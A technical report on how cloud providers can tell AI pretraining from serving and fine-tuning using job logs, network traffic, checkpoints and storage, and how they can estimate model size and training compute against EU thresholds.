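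Serving replicas are independent, so if each server in the reference cluster held one replica, losing a server would remove only 0.4% of capacity. The operator can start and stop replicas as demand changes, so each one can appear in the log as a small job with its own start and end. Models that span several servers need gang scheduling, but only within smaller groups of servers, such as DeepSeek's 18-server decode units.

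Scientific simulations also need all their machines at once, so a gang-scheduled job is not necessarily training a model. Slurm, the scheduler Meta's research clusters use, comes from scientific computing.

### What a job log contains

Shanghai AI Laboratory published a trace of two clusters, with 4,704 A100s in total, on which it developed language models from March to August 2023. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) lists the main fields of the job log: the submission, start and end times, the final status, the processors and memory requested, and the working directory. Slurm records more detailed final states, which distinguish a program error from a broken server or a time limit.

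| Field | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Machines requested | Hundreds of servers in one job suggest pretraining. One to four usually mean evaluation, debugging, small-scale training or a serving replica |
| Placement | Neighbouring servers suggest heavy traffic between them |
| Start time | A simultaneous start on all machines suggests gang scheduling |
| Duration | Days suggest training. Minutes suggest evaluation or an early error |
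| Exit state | A hardware failure suggests a large job. Running out of memory suggests a program still in testing |
| Resubmission | A job of the same size within minutes suggests a long run that restarts from checkpoints |

Placement is weak evidence of a job's type on clusters like Meta's, where Slurm places every job's machines close together when it can. Job names can be more informative, and the Shanghai researchers used them to sort jobs into pretraining, evaluation and other types. But customers can choose any name, so a provider can't rely on job names.

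A job's exit state can indicate its size and duration. On the larger Meta cluster, 60% of jobs completed, 24% ended with a program error, and the scheduler stopped 10% to make room for more important jobs. Hardware failures affected only 0.2% of jobs, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of the running time. A job that uses more machines for longer is more likely to have a hardware failure.

### The restart pattern of a long run

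A long training run rarely appears in the log as a single job. Meta's research clusters limited every job to seven days, so the 30-day reference run would need at least five jobs even if nothing broke. Kokolis and colleagues call the whole series a job run. When a health check stops a job, Slurm puts it back in the queue under the same job number. Other restarts may get a new number, and the provider then has to link the jobs by customer, size and timing.

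*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that, besides the 419 failures in 54 days of pretraining, the run had 47 planned interruptions, such as maintenance, for a total of more than eight interruptions a day. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times because automation handled the rest. The run still spent over 90% of its time on useful training.

Failure counts from several other sources can be compared after adjusting for cluster size. Duan and colleagues report one or two GPU failures a week while the language model BLOOM trained on 384 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives a failure rate for a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. Konishi and colleagues counted 21 faults on SAKURAONE in three months, and Lablup recorded 17 on its 63 servers in 55 days. The table assumes eight accelerators per server.

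| Run or cluster | Date | Servers | Interruptions or faults per 1,000 servers per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 2022 | 48 | 3.0–6.0 |
| Meta's two research clusters | 2023–2024 | About 2,000 and 1,000 | 6.5 and 2.3 |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | About 2,000 | 3.8 |
| SAKURAONE | January–March 2025 | 100 | 2.3 |
| Lablup's cluster | Late 2025 | 63 | 4.9 |
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job | Published 2026 | About 4,000 | 2.3 |

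The failure rates don't all cover the same events. BLOOM's covers only GPU failures, for example, while SAKURAONE's includes faults that threatened the cluster without stopping a job. But the rates are similar enough for a rough prediction. At 2.3 to 6.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day, the reference run would stop between 18 and 50 times in 30 days.

Some published failure counts are far higher, too high to be counts of stopped jobs. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) attributes about 44,000 failures in three months to a ByteDance system with 9,600 GPUs, or about one every three minutes. The system still spent 97% of its time on effective training, so most of these failures must have left the main job running or come from other jobs.

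Small jobs rarely restart. Kokolis and colleagues found that a 1,024-GPU job ran for 7.9 hours on average before a failure, compared with 47.7 days for an eight-GPU job. A fine-tuning job that runs on one server for a few days would usually finish without a hardware interruption.

The time before a restart depends on who or what restarts the job. Lablup's software retried failed sessions automatically, with a median of 11 minutes between attempts, and the middle half of the intervals fell between 10 and 11 minutes. Such regular timing is a sign of automation. Only four of the 12 series of retries succeeded, and the series averaged about six attempts, so one failure could look in the log like six jobs of the same size, roughly 11 minutes apart.

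Restarts by hand are less regular. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a project in which someone had to submit a new job after every interruption. In the Shanghai trace, the median time to restart after an infrastructure failure ranged from almost zero to 44 minutes, depending on the kind of failure. The averages were much longer, at almost ten hours for network errors. A provider that looked only for resubmission within minutes would miss some of these restarts. Slurm can also hold a job in the queue until another ends, so the next job of the same size may already be waiting when the first one fails.

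A restarted job usually requests the same number of machines as before, but sometimes runs on a slightly different set. Lablup's cluster had 60 training servers and three spares. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes pretraining a 65-billion-parameter model on 60 servers, with four spares. When a server failed, the K2 team replaced it with a spare and relaunched the job from the latest checkpoint. In Lablup's records, three servers accounted for more than half of the cases in which operators excluded a server from a job.

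Jobs also restart for reasons other than hardware failures. Lablup's cluster ran 224 multi-server sessions in 73 days, about three a day, which is far more than its 17 recorded failures could explain. The provider itself causes some interruptions. *TrainMover* (2024) notes that operators of shared clusters often move jobs to other servers to avoid network congestion, and that training hardware needs frequent updates. The provider knows when it made these moves and updates, so it can leave the resulting restarts out of its count.

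A faulty job can also restart repeatedly. On one of Meta's clusters, a 1,024-GPU job failed and went back into the queue 35 times. Its restarts pushed other customers' jobs off the machines 548 times, so the interruptions also appeared in those jobs' records.

### One project's jobs on SAKURAONE

Konishi and colleagues published unusually clear job records from SAKURAONE, because one project had all 800 of the cluster's H100s to itself and they knew what the project was doing. The project continued pretraining two medical models, then moved on to fine-tuning. The records, from January to March 2025, show that it used the cluster unevenly.

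Single-server jobs made up 76.9% of all jobs but took only 1.8% of accelerator time (the number of accelerators multiplied by the hours a job held them). Jobs on 17 or more servers made up 3.3% of jobs and took 73.3% of accelerator time. Most jobs ended within tens of minutes, but 13.6% of those on 17 to 32 servers ran for more than a week. A provider that flagged only large jobs lasting over a week would miss about six in seven jobs of that size. It would do better to consider all the large jobs in a project together.

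Jobs with the status "cancelled" took 73.5% of accelerator time, but many of them may have trained successfully. Researchers rarely know in advance how many steps a run will need, so they set a high maximum and stop the job when the loss and test results no longer improve. Jobs with the status "failed" made up 16.9% of jobs but took only 0.3% of accelerator time, because most of them failed soon after starting.

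The Shanghai trace shows the same pattern. Cancelled jobs made up about 7% of jobs but used over 60% of GPU resources. Users cancelled jobs for two further reasons. They paused runs to adjust settings after the loss suddenly jumped, and sometimes a hardware problem froze a job without producing an error, so it held its machines until someone noticed and cancelled it. A job recorded as cancelled may therefore have failed or succeeded. Completed jobs used only 20–30% of GPU resources in Shanghai, so a provider that counted only completed jobs would miss most of the computation.

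### Other clusters, from 2017 to 2026

Older traces show no such concentration. Jobs on Microsoft's Philly cluster, which the Shanghai researchers used for comparison, averaged 1.9 GPUs in 2017. Jobs in Alibaba's 2020 trace averaged 0.7, because several could share a GPU, and single-GPU jobs took more than 68% of GPU time. Those clusters ran many kinds of AI work, mostly on small models, so a threshold for "large" jobs based on them would be far too low today.

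By 2023, single-GPU jobs used less than 2% of GPU time on the two Shanghai clusters. On the newer cluster, pretraining made up 3.2% of jobs and used 94.0% of GPU time, while evaluation made up 92.9% of jobs and used 0.8%. Pretraining jobs often ran on more than 100 GPUs, and evaluation jobs usually ran on fewer than four. Evaluation is a form of inference, so this is direct evidence that job size can separate some inference from pretraining.

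Duration distinguished pretraining from other jobs less clearly. The median pretraining job lasted longer than the median job of other types, but less than ten times as long, and fewer than 5% of all jobs lasted more than a day. The researchers attribute this to frequent failures, which cut long runs into short jobs.

The evaluation jobs may also help identify pretraining. The laboratory tested every checkpoint during pretraining on around 60 datasets, and at first submitted each dataset as a separate job. A large, long-running job alongside regular batches of small, short ones is therefore likely to be training a language model. Later software combined several datasets into one job, which would leave fewer jobs in each batch.

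Meta's research clusters in 2023 and 2024 were more mixed, but large jobs still used most of the GPU time. More than 90% of jobs needed less than one server and together used less than 10% of GPU time. Jobs on 256 or more GPUs took 66% of GPU time on one cluster and 52% on the other.

None of these language-model traces shows how a large chatbot service would appear in the same scheduler's records. Shanghai AI Laboratory served its models from a separate cluster, and the SAKURAONE project did not serve users. The 2026 Alibaba trace includes online inference, but not the pretraining of the largest models. The published evidence therefore supports using job size to tell pretraining from testing and debugging, but the case for using it to tell pretraining from large-scale serving is based mainly on how the two kinds of work operate.

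### Training that continues after a failure

Elastic training lets the number of machines change during a run. If a machine fails, the others continue while it recovers or a replacement joins, so the log no longer shows the whole job restarting.

Salpekar and colleagues developed such a method because full restarts took too much time at around 100,000 GPUs. They estimate that a failure would occur every 18 minutes and that recovery would take up to 10, leaving as little as eight minutes of useful training in every 18, or 44%. Part of the delay is the time needed to start the software that connects the GPUs, which rose from 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs to about 200 seconds on 98,000.

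In the simplest kind of restart, the job returns all its GPUs to Meta's private cloud and requests them again, which can take up to five minutes. The scheduler would record a clear end and a new start. Keeping a few GPUs on standby saves most of that time, but the job then keeps its machines throughout, and the log may show only a replaced server.

Elastic training goes further by treating each replica, which at this scale takes up thousands of GPUs, as a separate unit:

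1. A GPU fails, and its replica leaves the job.
2. The other replicas go on training and exchange gradients without it.
3. The failed replica restarts and copies the current model from the others.
4. It contributes a gradient of zero to the next exchange, receives the same total as everyone else, and is then up to date.

In Meta's measurements on 98,000 GPUs, this reduced the pause in training to three minutes and raised the share of useful time to 80%. Salpekar and colleagues found no significant loss of quality in the final model, but that result is less certain because they tested it on 256 GPUs and extrapolated.

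Each replica in the reference run is one server, so the elastic version would lose 1/256 of its capacity after a failure and keep running. Its log would show one 30-day job in which single servers dropped out and returned, much like a serving fleet where a replica occasionally breaks.

Smaller training runs currently have little financial reason to replace ordinary restarts with faster recovery. Meta lost only about 3–5% of GPU time to ordinary restarts at 32,000 GPUs, and a 2,048-GPU run should normally lose less. But research systems such as Varuna, Bamboo and Oobleck use fast recovery to train on cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time. A customer could use such a system to train at low priority, which mostly indicated offline inference in the Alibaba trace.

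### Machines reserved for months

When a customer reserves servers for months and runs its own scheduler, the provider has only the allocation record, not these job details. SAKURAONE was an exception because the project with exclusive use of it rented it as a managed service.

Repair requests would add little evidence because they would reveal only a small fraction of the interruptions. On SAKURAONE, restarting the server fixed 10 of the 21 faults, and only three needed replacement hardware.

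A large inference fleet under a permanent reservation would have the same allocation record as a long training run. A customer who has already paid for the machines saves nothing by returning them when demand falls, so the fleet can stay the same size for months.

Even without seeing the customer's scheduler, the provider can still tell training from serving by comparing the times of hardware failures with its network counters. At the rates in the table, a 256-server cluster would have between 18 and 50 failures a month. During ordinary synchronous training, every failure stops traffic between servers across the whole job, usually for minutes or longer. In a serving fleet, a failure stops only one replica, which might be a single server or a group of 18. Elastic training would look like serving in this comparison, so the provider would also have to look for gradients passing between the remaining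 replicas.

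## Estimating model size and training compute from traffic and timing

Once a provider has concluded that a job is pretraining, it can use the same records to estimate the model's size and the computation the run has used. Legal thresholds are based on computation, but this section starts with model size because it is easier to measure and helps in estimating computation.

### From gradient traffic to parameter count

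The formula for the gradient exchange gives the traffic for a model of known size. Solving it for the number of parameters gives

P = b × n / (2 × s) × m / (m − 1)

where b is the number of bytes each accelerator sends through its network card per step, n the number of accelerators per replica, s the bytes per gradient value and m the number of replicas. With 256 replicas the last factor is almost exactly 1. For the reference run,

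35 GB × 8 / (2 × 2 bytes) = 70 billion parameters.

The provider has to find the average traffic rate and the step period separately, then multiply them to get the bytes per step. Here, 7 GB a second for 5 seconds gives 35 GB. Counters read once a minute give the average rate, but finding the period takes readings every second or detailed flow records. Without the period, the provider can tell only that the model has 14 billion parameters for every second of step time, which fits both a 70-billion-parameter model with a 5-second step and a 140-billion-parameter model with a 10-second step.

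A provider can work out the number of accelerators per replica from flow records. In the reference run, the records would show eight groups of 256 accelerators, with each group exchanging gradients only among its own members. Dividing the run's 2,048 accelerators by 256 gives eight per replica.

No traffic record shows the bytes per gradient value, so the provider has to assume two or four.

The provider also has to add up all the gradient traffic in a step, because the size of a single message says little about the model. *NIXT* (2026), which presents a monitoring tool for collective operations, compared pretraining runs of models with 15 billion and 340 billion parameters. The larger model's main exchanges between servers used messages of only 13 to 27 MB. Model size affected the messages indirectly, through the way the developers divided the job. The tool samples operations instead of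 recording all of them, so its totals varied between runs. A provider that relies on sampled flow records would have the same problem and should take the byte totals from port counters.

### Errors in the parameter count

The table shows the model size a provider would infer for the reference run if it made each mistake on its own. The true size is 70 billion parameters.

| Mistake | Inferred parameters |
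|---|---|
| Assumes two-byte gradients when the run sends four-byte ones | 140 billion |
| Assumes four-byte gradients when the run sends two-byte ones | 35 billion |
| Counts bytes sent and received together | 140 billion |
| Treats a run that also divides its weights among replicas as plain data parallelism | 105 billion |
| Overlooks that the switches add up the gradients | 35 billion |
| Takes one card's traffic for the whole gradient | 8.75 billion |

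The provider can avoid some of these mistakes with its own records, since it knows whether its counters cover traffic sent, received or both. Some InfiniBand switches can add up gradients as they pass through, so that each accelerator sends its gradient once instead of almost twice. The provider runs the switches, so it can check whether this feature is on.

Divided weights are harder to recognize. In ZeRO-3 and FSDP, each accelerator stores only part of the weights and gathers the rest during the step. Avesani and colleagues estimate that this produces 1.5 times the usual traffic, which gives the 105 billion in the table. *MonkeyTree* (2026), a study of how to move training jobs between servers to avoid congestion, instead treats FSDP as producing the same volume as plain data parallelism. Both can be right, because an accelerator that keeps the gathered weights from the forward pass does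 not have to fetch them again for the backward pass. A provider can look for divided weights by checking for extra traffic during the forward pass.

Not knowing how the model is divided among accelerators can cause much larger errors. Tensor-parallel traffic stays on NVLink and doesn't affect the estimate, but pipeline traffic does. In the GPT-3 benchmark on SAKURAONE, an accelerator in the first pipeline stage sent about 35 GB of activations and 8 GB of gradients per step. A provider that treated all 43 GB as gradients and correctly counted 64 accelerators per replica would infer a model of more than 900 billion parameters, about five times the true 175 billion. If it also assumed one replica per server, it would infer about 90 billion, half the true number. It would have to separate the activations from the gradients to get the right answer.

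Retransmitted packets and packet headers inflate the byte count, usually by a few percent, and gaps in flow collection reduce it. When communication overlaps with computation, it is harder to tell where one step ends and the next begins. Averaging over an hour of steps removes most of that error if the provider has the step length right, but if it mistakes two steps for one, the estimate doubles.

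The formula also counts only the weights the run updates. If a job keeps most of its weights fixed, the estimate leaves them out because they have no gradients.

### Checkpoints as an independent check

The provider can also estimate the model's size from the size of a checkpoint. Checkpoint size doesn't depend on how the developers divided the job or how the accelerators exchange gradients, so the mistakes in the table don't affect this estimate.

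Estimating model size from a checkpoint is also ambiguous, because the result depends on the number of bytes saved per parameter. If the reference run's 840 GB checkpoint holds 12 bytes per parameter, the model has 70 billion parameters, and at 14 bytes it has 60 billion. If the file held only two-byte weights, the model would have 420 billion. The estimate from gradient traffic is 70 billion with two-byte gradients or 35 billion with four-byte ones. The two methods agree closely only at around 60 to 70 billion, so the provider can also conclude that the gradients use two bytes.

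The check is weaker for compressed or partial checkpoints and unavailable for those that stay on the servers' own disks.

### Two estimates of training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods for estimating training compute under the EU AI Act. The guidelines are written for model developers, who know their own settings, but a cloud provider can use the same formulas with less information.

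The hardware-based method multiplies the number of accelerators N, the peak rate of each one H, the utilization U and the duration L:

C = N × H × U × L

At an assumed utilization of 40%, the reference run comes to

2,048 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

The architecture-based method counts the arithmetic that the model needs. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition for every token, which makes two operations. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) uses the same approximation to estimate the cost of inference. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations. The total is

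C ≈ 6 × P × D

where D is the number of training tokens.

A provider doesn't know D, the number of training tokens, but it can estimate it by combining the two formulas. Dividing 2.1 × 10^24 by 6 × 70 billion gives about 5 × 10^12 tokens, and dividing that by the run's 518,400 steps gives 9.6 million tokens per step. This is 15% higher than the actual batch of 8.4 million tokens because the run used 35% of the chips' peak speed, not the assumed 40%.

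This calculation can't confirm the compute estimate, because the token count comes from the same guess about utilization. Storage reads may provide a separate token count. The reference run reads about 17 TB of text in 30 days, which at four bytes per token is 4.35 × 10^12 tokens. The second formula then gives 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP without any assumption about the chips.

That works only if the run reads each token from the provider's storage every time it trains on it. Lablup's servers copied their data into main memory at the start, and some developers train on the same data many times. One model in the European Commission's examples trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so a provider that counted one reading of the dataset would underestimate its compute by a factor of 164.

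### Utilization and number format

Utilization, the share of the chip's peak arithmetic that the job performs, is the weakest input in the hardware-based method. Monitoring tools often use the same word for the share of time a chip is busy, but a busy chip may be far below its peak, for example while it waits for data from memory. A provider that put a busy-time reading of 95% into the formula would get 5 × 10^24 FLOP for the reference run, 2.7 times the true amount.

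A compute estimate based on chip-hours and a plausible utilization rate can be far off, as one of the European Commission's examples shows. The Commission estimates that a language model with 1 billion parameters took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, based on 370,000 H100 hours at an assumed 50% utilization. By the architecture-based formula, that much compute would correspond to about 110 trillion training tokens, three times as many as for any other language model in the same list. Either the chips ran far below half their peak speed, or the hours included other work.

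The peak rate depends on the number format. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, so a run in 8-bit arithmetic can count for up to twice as much compute on the same chips in the same time.

| Assumption for the reference run | Estimated compute |
|---|---|
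| 34% of the 16-bit peak | 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 40% of the 16-bit peak | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 50% of the 16-bit peak | 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 40% of the 8-bit peak | 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 100% of the 16-bit peak | 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 100% of the 8-bit peak | 10.5 × 10^24 FLOP |

If the provider knows the batch size, the step period can help identify the number format. The GPT-3 benchmark on SAKURAONE processed about 2.1 million tokens per step, which takes 2.2 × 10^18 operations, and its 256 H100s completed each step in 11.6 seconds. That speed is 75% of their peak in 16-bit arithmetic, which is implausibly high for a large training run, but only 37% of their peak in 8-bit arithmetic, so the benchmark probably did much of its work in 8-bit. A provider that assumed 40% of the 16-bit peak would have estimated little more than half the actual compute.

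The batch size is usually unknown, and the step period gives only an upper limit on it. At its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the reference cluster could process at most 24 million tokens in 5 seconds.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, gradient traffic and checkpoints reflect the total number of parameters, because training can change all of them, but compute depends on the active parameters, the ones that process a given token. The European Commission presents the formula that uses total parameters as an approximation for some dense models only.

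According to its technical report, DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP with the active parameters and 6 × 10^25 with the total. Only the second estimate exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

The hardware-based estimate doesn't have this error because it doesn't use the parameter count. If the provider also has a token count from storage, it can divide the hardware-based estimate by six times the token count to find the number of active parameters. Any error in the utilization guess carries over to the result.

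*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, covers the same two methods and lists complex architectures as one of the difficulties.

### What stays undetermined

If a run fits inside one rack and saves its checkpoints locally, the provider cannot measure the parameter count. The hardware-based estimate then gives only the product of active parameters and tokens. A compute total of 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP could come from either a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion tokens or a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 50 trillion.

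Even with full traffic records, the provider can't tell whether the tokens were new text or repeats. It also can't tell useful steps from steps the developer later discarded, since both produce the same traffic. A developer might discard steps, for example, by returning to an earlier checkpoint after the loss jumps.

Some developers save memory by discarding activations in the forward pass and recomputing them in the backward pass. Recomputing the entire forward pass means that training takes eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six, which is a third more work. Measurements of the chips' work include this recomputation, but the European Commission allows developers to leave it out when they count training compute. The provider probably could not separate the recomputation from the other work without access to the customer's software.

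### Upper bounds from allocated hardware

Heim and colleagues note that even when a provider can't classify a customer's work, the allocation record gives an upper bound on the compute used in any single run.

The bound is only as reliable as the assumed peak rate. With the 16-bit rate, the reference run cannot exceed 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so the allocation record alone would put it below the EU threshold. With the 8-bit rate, the bound is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold. In practice no large job comes close to the 8-bit peak. In a benchmark designed for low-precision arithmetic, Konishi and colleagues measured 442 trillion operations a second per H100, 22% of that peak.

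A more realistic utilization makes the estimate more useful, but then it is no longer a strict upper bound. Heim and colleagues' illustration, a run of 10^26 operations on around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization, is of this kind. Recomputing it with the 16-bit peak gives

10^26 / (989 × 10^12 × 0.34 × 7,776,000 seconds) ≈ 38,000 H100s.

The original figure of 60,000 H100s would be right at a utilization of about 22%. If a regulator used it as the threshold for examining customers, the regulator would miss a customer who trained a reportable model on 40,000. To be certain of missing nobody, the regulator would have to assume that chips run at their full 8-bit peak, which would lower the threshold to about 6,500 H100s for 90 days. Most customers with that many chips would be far below 10^26 operations.

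*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a simpler use of these estimates, which is to check how much compute a provider supplies to restricted customers. The provider would apply the hardware-based formula to each customer's allocation logs and billing records, then report the totals twice a year to BIS or accredited auditors. It wouldn't need to know which part of the compute went into training, because the rule would limit each customer's total.

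Applying a compute threshold to a single training run requires separating training compute from inference compute. Suppose a developer with its own data center runs 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization, for a total of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes secure components that would enforce rules on AI chips, describes a developer that falsely declares 80% of its compute as inference. If the developer in this example did the same, the remaining 20% would be only 3 × 10^25 FLOP, well below a threshold of 10^26. Monitoring the connections between servers could expose the false declaration if the training needs a fast network.

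According to the proposal, a developer that presents one large run as several unrelated, consecutive runs is harder to catch. A storage log might help, because each later run has to load the weights that the previous one saved. The proposed components would count operations on the chips themselves, so nobody would have to estimate utilization.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a scheme in which a data center keeps a register of what its chips have done, and inspectors verify parts of it, for example by rerunning some of the declared work. The operator would then have to show that the unverified chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run. Each verified hour lowers the upper bound on the compute the operator could have hidden. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult against a well-resourced state, partly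 because several small data centers might train one model together.

### The accuracy that thresholds require

The European Commission expects a developer to document its assumptions and to give an estimate that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer that reports less than about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP is therefore below the EU threshold even if the true figure is 30% higher.

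A cloud provider working from outside can rarely estimate training compute precisely. Not knowing the number format can double or halve the estimate, recomputation can add a third, and utilization could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 50% of peak. A fair margin of error is a factor of two or three in either direction. With a factor of three, the provider could not say firmly whether a run passed 10^25 FLOP if its estimate fell between 3.3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate for the reference run, 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, is below that range, so the provider could conclude that the run used less than 10^25 FLOP.

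An error of this size is acceptable for screening, because the provider can clear customers far below the threshold and ask the rest for their batch size, number format and model architecture. It is too large to determine whether a particular run exceeded the threshold.

Lower compute thresholds are harder to rule out. The European Commission uses 10^23 FLOP, together with the ability to generate language, images or video, as an indication that a model is general-purpose. At 40% of its 16-bit peak, the reference cluster would reach 10^23 FLOP in about 34 hours, so the provider could rarely rule this out for a customer who rented that many chips for a few days.

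The legal measure of training compute also differs from anything a single provider can measure. For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission counts the computation that contributes to the model's capabilities before release, including computation used to generate private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the computation for all 100, which would look like inference to the provider. Evaluations and failed experiments don't count, though they appear in the same customer's records. A provider could therefore measure every chip perfectly and still overestimate or underestimate the legal total. Reinforcement learning makes the accounting even harder.

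### Tests on real traffic

No published study appears to have estimated parameter counts or training compute from a cloud's network traffic and compared the results with the customers' own figures. Lockwood's checkpoint estimates are the closest work on storage, but he didn't have the true sizes either.

The closest test on network traffic measured several of the inputs. Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, describe a system that Huawei Cloud uses to find the causes of slow training on a platform where it can't see customers' settings. The network switches copy traffic to a separate server, which records the start time, addresses, size and duration of each flow. The software then works in stages:

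1. It links all accelerators that exchange data between servers and merges groups that occupy the same servers, since tensor parallelism inside the servers leaves no trace at the switches.
2. It divides the flows between each pair of accelerators into steps by looking for long gaps.
3. It classifies a pair as pipeline parallelism if the flows in a typical step are all the same size, and as data parallelism if the sizes vary.
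4. It corrects mistakes by treating accelerators as one data-parallel group if a chain of data-parallel pairs connects them.
5. It marks the end of each step at the end of the gradient exchange.

The system found 19 training jobs from one minute of traffic on 2,880 GPUs, and the researchers checked this result with the internal teams that ran the jobs. On five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each, it classified every pair correctly from one minute of data, compared with 96% accuracy without the correction in the fourth stage. For one 1,024-GPU job, the reconstructed timeline differed from the software's record by less than 0.3%.

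These results cover the step period, the group size and the separation of pipeline traffic from gradients. Mixing the two kinds of traffic caused the fivefold error in the GPT-3 example. The flow records also contain byte counts, so the system's operator could probably estimate parameter counts with little extra work if it assumed a gradient format, but Jiang and colleagues did not try this. They tested only internal jobs because customers' configurations were private, and every job was already known to be training. The method relies on two kinds of traffic between servers, so the expert exchanges of a large mixture-of-experts model might cause errors.

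Two systems support the assumption that training traffic is regular enough for such measurements, though both were built to find network faults and neither estimates model size. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2025) report in *SkeletonHunter* that their system found 4,816 faults with 98.2% precision during six months in production, using the stable pattern of network paths in large training jobs. Gavrilenko, Amir and colleagues (2025) rely on the same predictability to detect faults that the network hardware doesn't report.

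*FLINT* (2026) identifies neural-network architectures from 5G radio signals while devices train a shared model. Choosing among architectures is easier than measuring a model's size.

In the 64-server job on SAKURAONE, the busiest port carried 22.6 GB a second in both directions combined, or about 11.3 GB each way. With one replica per server and two-byte gradients, this corresponds to 22.6 billion parameters for every second of step time. A model of 70 billion parameters, the size the project was training, would fit a step of 3.1 seconds. Checking this estimate would require knowing the step time and how the job divided its model, and Konishi and colleagues report neither.

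## Telling fine-tuning from pretraining

Full fine-tuning repeats the same training step as pretraining, so a minute of network traffic from either job would look the same if they used the same machines, model and batch size. To tell them apart, a provider has to compare the jobs' size and length, how much data they read and what they load at the start.

### Full fine-tuning

Suppose a company fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of its own text. It rents eight H100 servers, and each one processes as many tokens per step as a server in the reference run. Each accelerator then sends

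2 × 7/8 × 17.5 GB ≈ 31 GB

through its network card in every step, compared with 35 GB in the reference run. The step still takes about 5 seconds, so one server's port counters would show almost the same traffic for both jobs.

The fine-tuning job as a whole is far smaller than the reference pretraining run. It finishes in about 3,800 steps, or a little over five hours, and reads 4 GB of text instead of 17 TB. It must first load the pretrained model, which takes up 140 GB at two bytes per weight, 35 times the size of the text.

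A provider can't tell fine-tuning from pretraining by duration or number of machines alone. With 1% of the reference run's data, the same eight servers would need nearly ten days. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of AI's effects on power systems, reports that typical training runs use thousands of accelerators for several days to months, so ten days is within the range for pretraining. A company could also pretrain a much smaller model on eight servers.

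A better test is the number of training tokens per weight. For a dense model, the provider can work it out from its estimates of compute C and parameter count P:

D / P = C / (6 × P²)

The reference run trains on about 62 tokens per weight and DeepSeek-V3 on about 22, by its published figures, while the five-hour fine-tuning job trains on 0.014. A model that starts from random weights learns very little from so few tokens, so a job with such a low ratio almost certainly started from a trained model. Because the formula squares P, a twofold error in the parameter count changes the ratio fourfold. That is too small to confuse the two kinds of job here, because their ratios differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

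### Low-rank adaptation

LoRA adds two small matrices beside each large matrix that the developer wants to adapt. If the large matrix turns a vector of length a into one of length b, the small ones have r × a and b × r entries, where r is the rank, a small number that the developer chooses. LoRA therefore adds r × (a + b) weights for each large matrix.

A typical 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers, each with four attention matrices. The query and output matrices both turn 8,192 numbers into 8,192, while the key and value matrices turn 8,192 into 1,024. At rank 16, LoRA adds

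16 × (16,384 + 16,384 + 9,216 + 9,216) = 819,200 weights

per layer, or about 65.5 million in total. Their gradient takes up 131 MB, about a thousand times less than the full model's 140 GB. If the job ran on eight servers, each accelerator would send about 29 MB per step, which its network card can do in less than a millisecond. Averaged over a minute, that is about 0.01% of the card's capacity.

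The rest of the step changes much less. The forward pass still uses all the weights, and the backward pass still goes through the layers to reach the added weights. The backward pass skips only the gradients of the fixed weights, which saves about half its work. LoRA therefore needs about four operations per parameter per token instead of six, and the tensor-parallel traffic inside the server stays about the same. A provider that applied the gradient formula to this job would infer a model with 65 million parameters, and a compute estimate based on that figure would be several hundred times too low.

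Many LoRA jobs never use the network between servers. Konishi and colleagues ran an industry benchmark that fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with LoRA, but did not submit the results for official verification.

| Servers | Time | Server-minutes used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.4 minutes | 28 |
| 8 | 4.8 minutes | 38 |
| 64 | 1.9 minutes | 124 |
| 96 | 1.3 minutes | 121 |

The 96-server job was 23 times as fast as the single-server job but used over four times as much machine time. A customer who pays by the hour therefore has a good reason to use one server. The single-server job ran as two replicas of four accelerators each, so even its gradient exchange stayed on NVLink.

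Storage traffic would also be small. Including the optimizer's averages, a LoRA checkpoint for this model is less than 1 GB, compared with 840 GB for a full one. A single-server LoRA job loads 140 GB of weights, exchanges nothing with other servers and writes very little, so its network and storage traffic looks much like that of a server doing bulk inference.

Measuring the chip's power can show the difference, but it requires equipment at the server. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power draw of one H200 during inference, full fine-tuning and LoRA. The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, which is shorter in LoRA because LoRA updates far fewer weights.

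### Continued pretraining

Developers also continue pretraining a finished model on hundreds of billions of tokens, for example to teach it a new language or a specialist field. These runs start from trained weights, as fine-tuning does, but their traffic and duration are those of pretraining.

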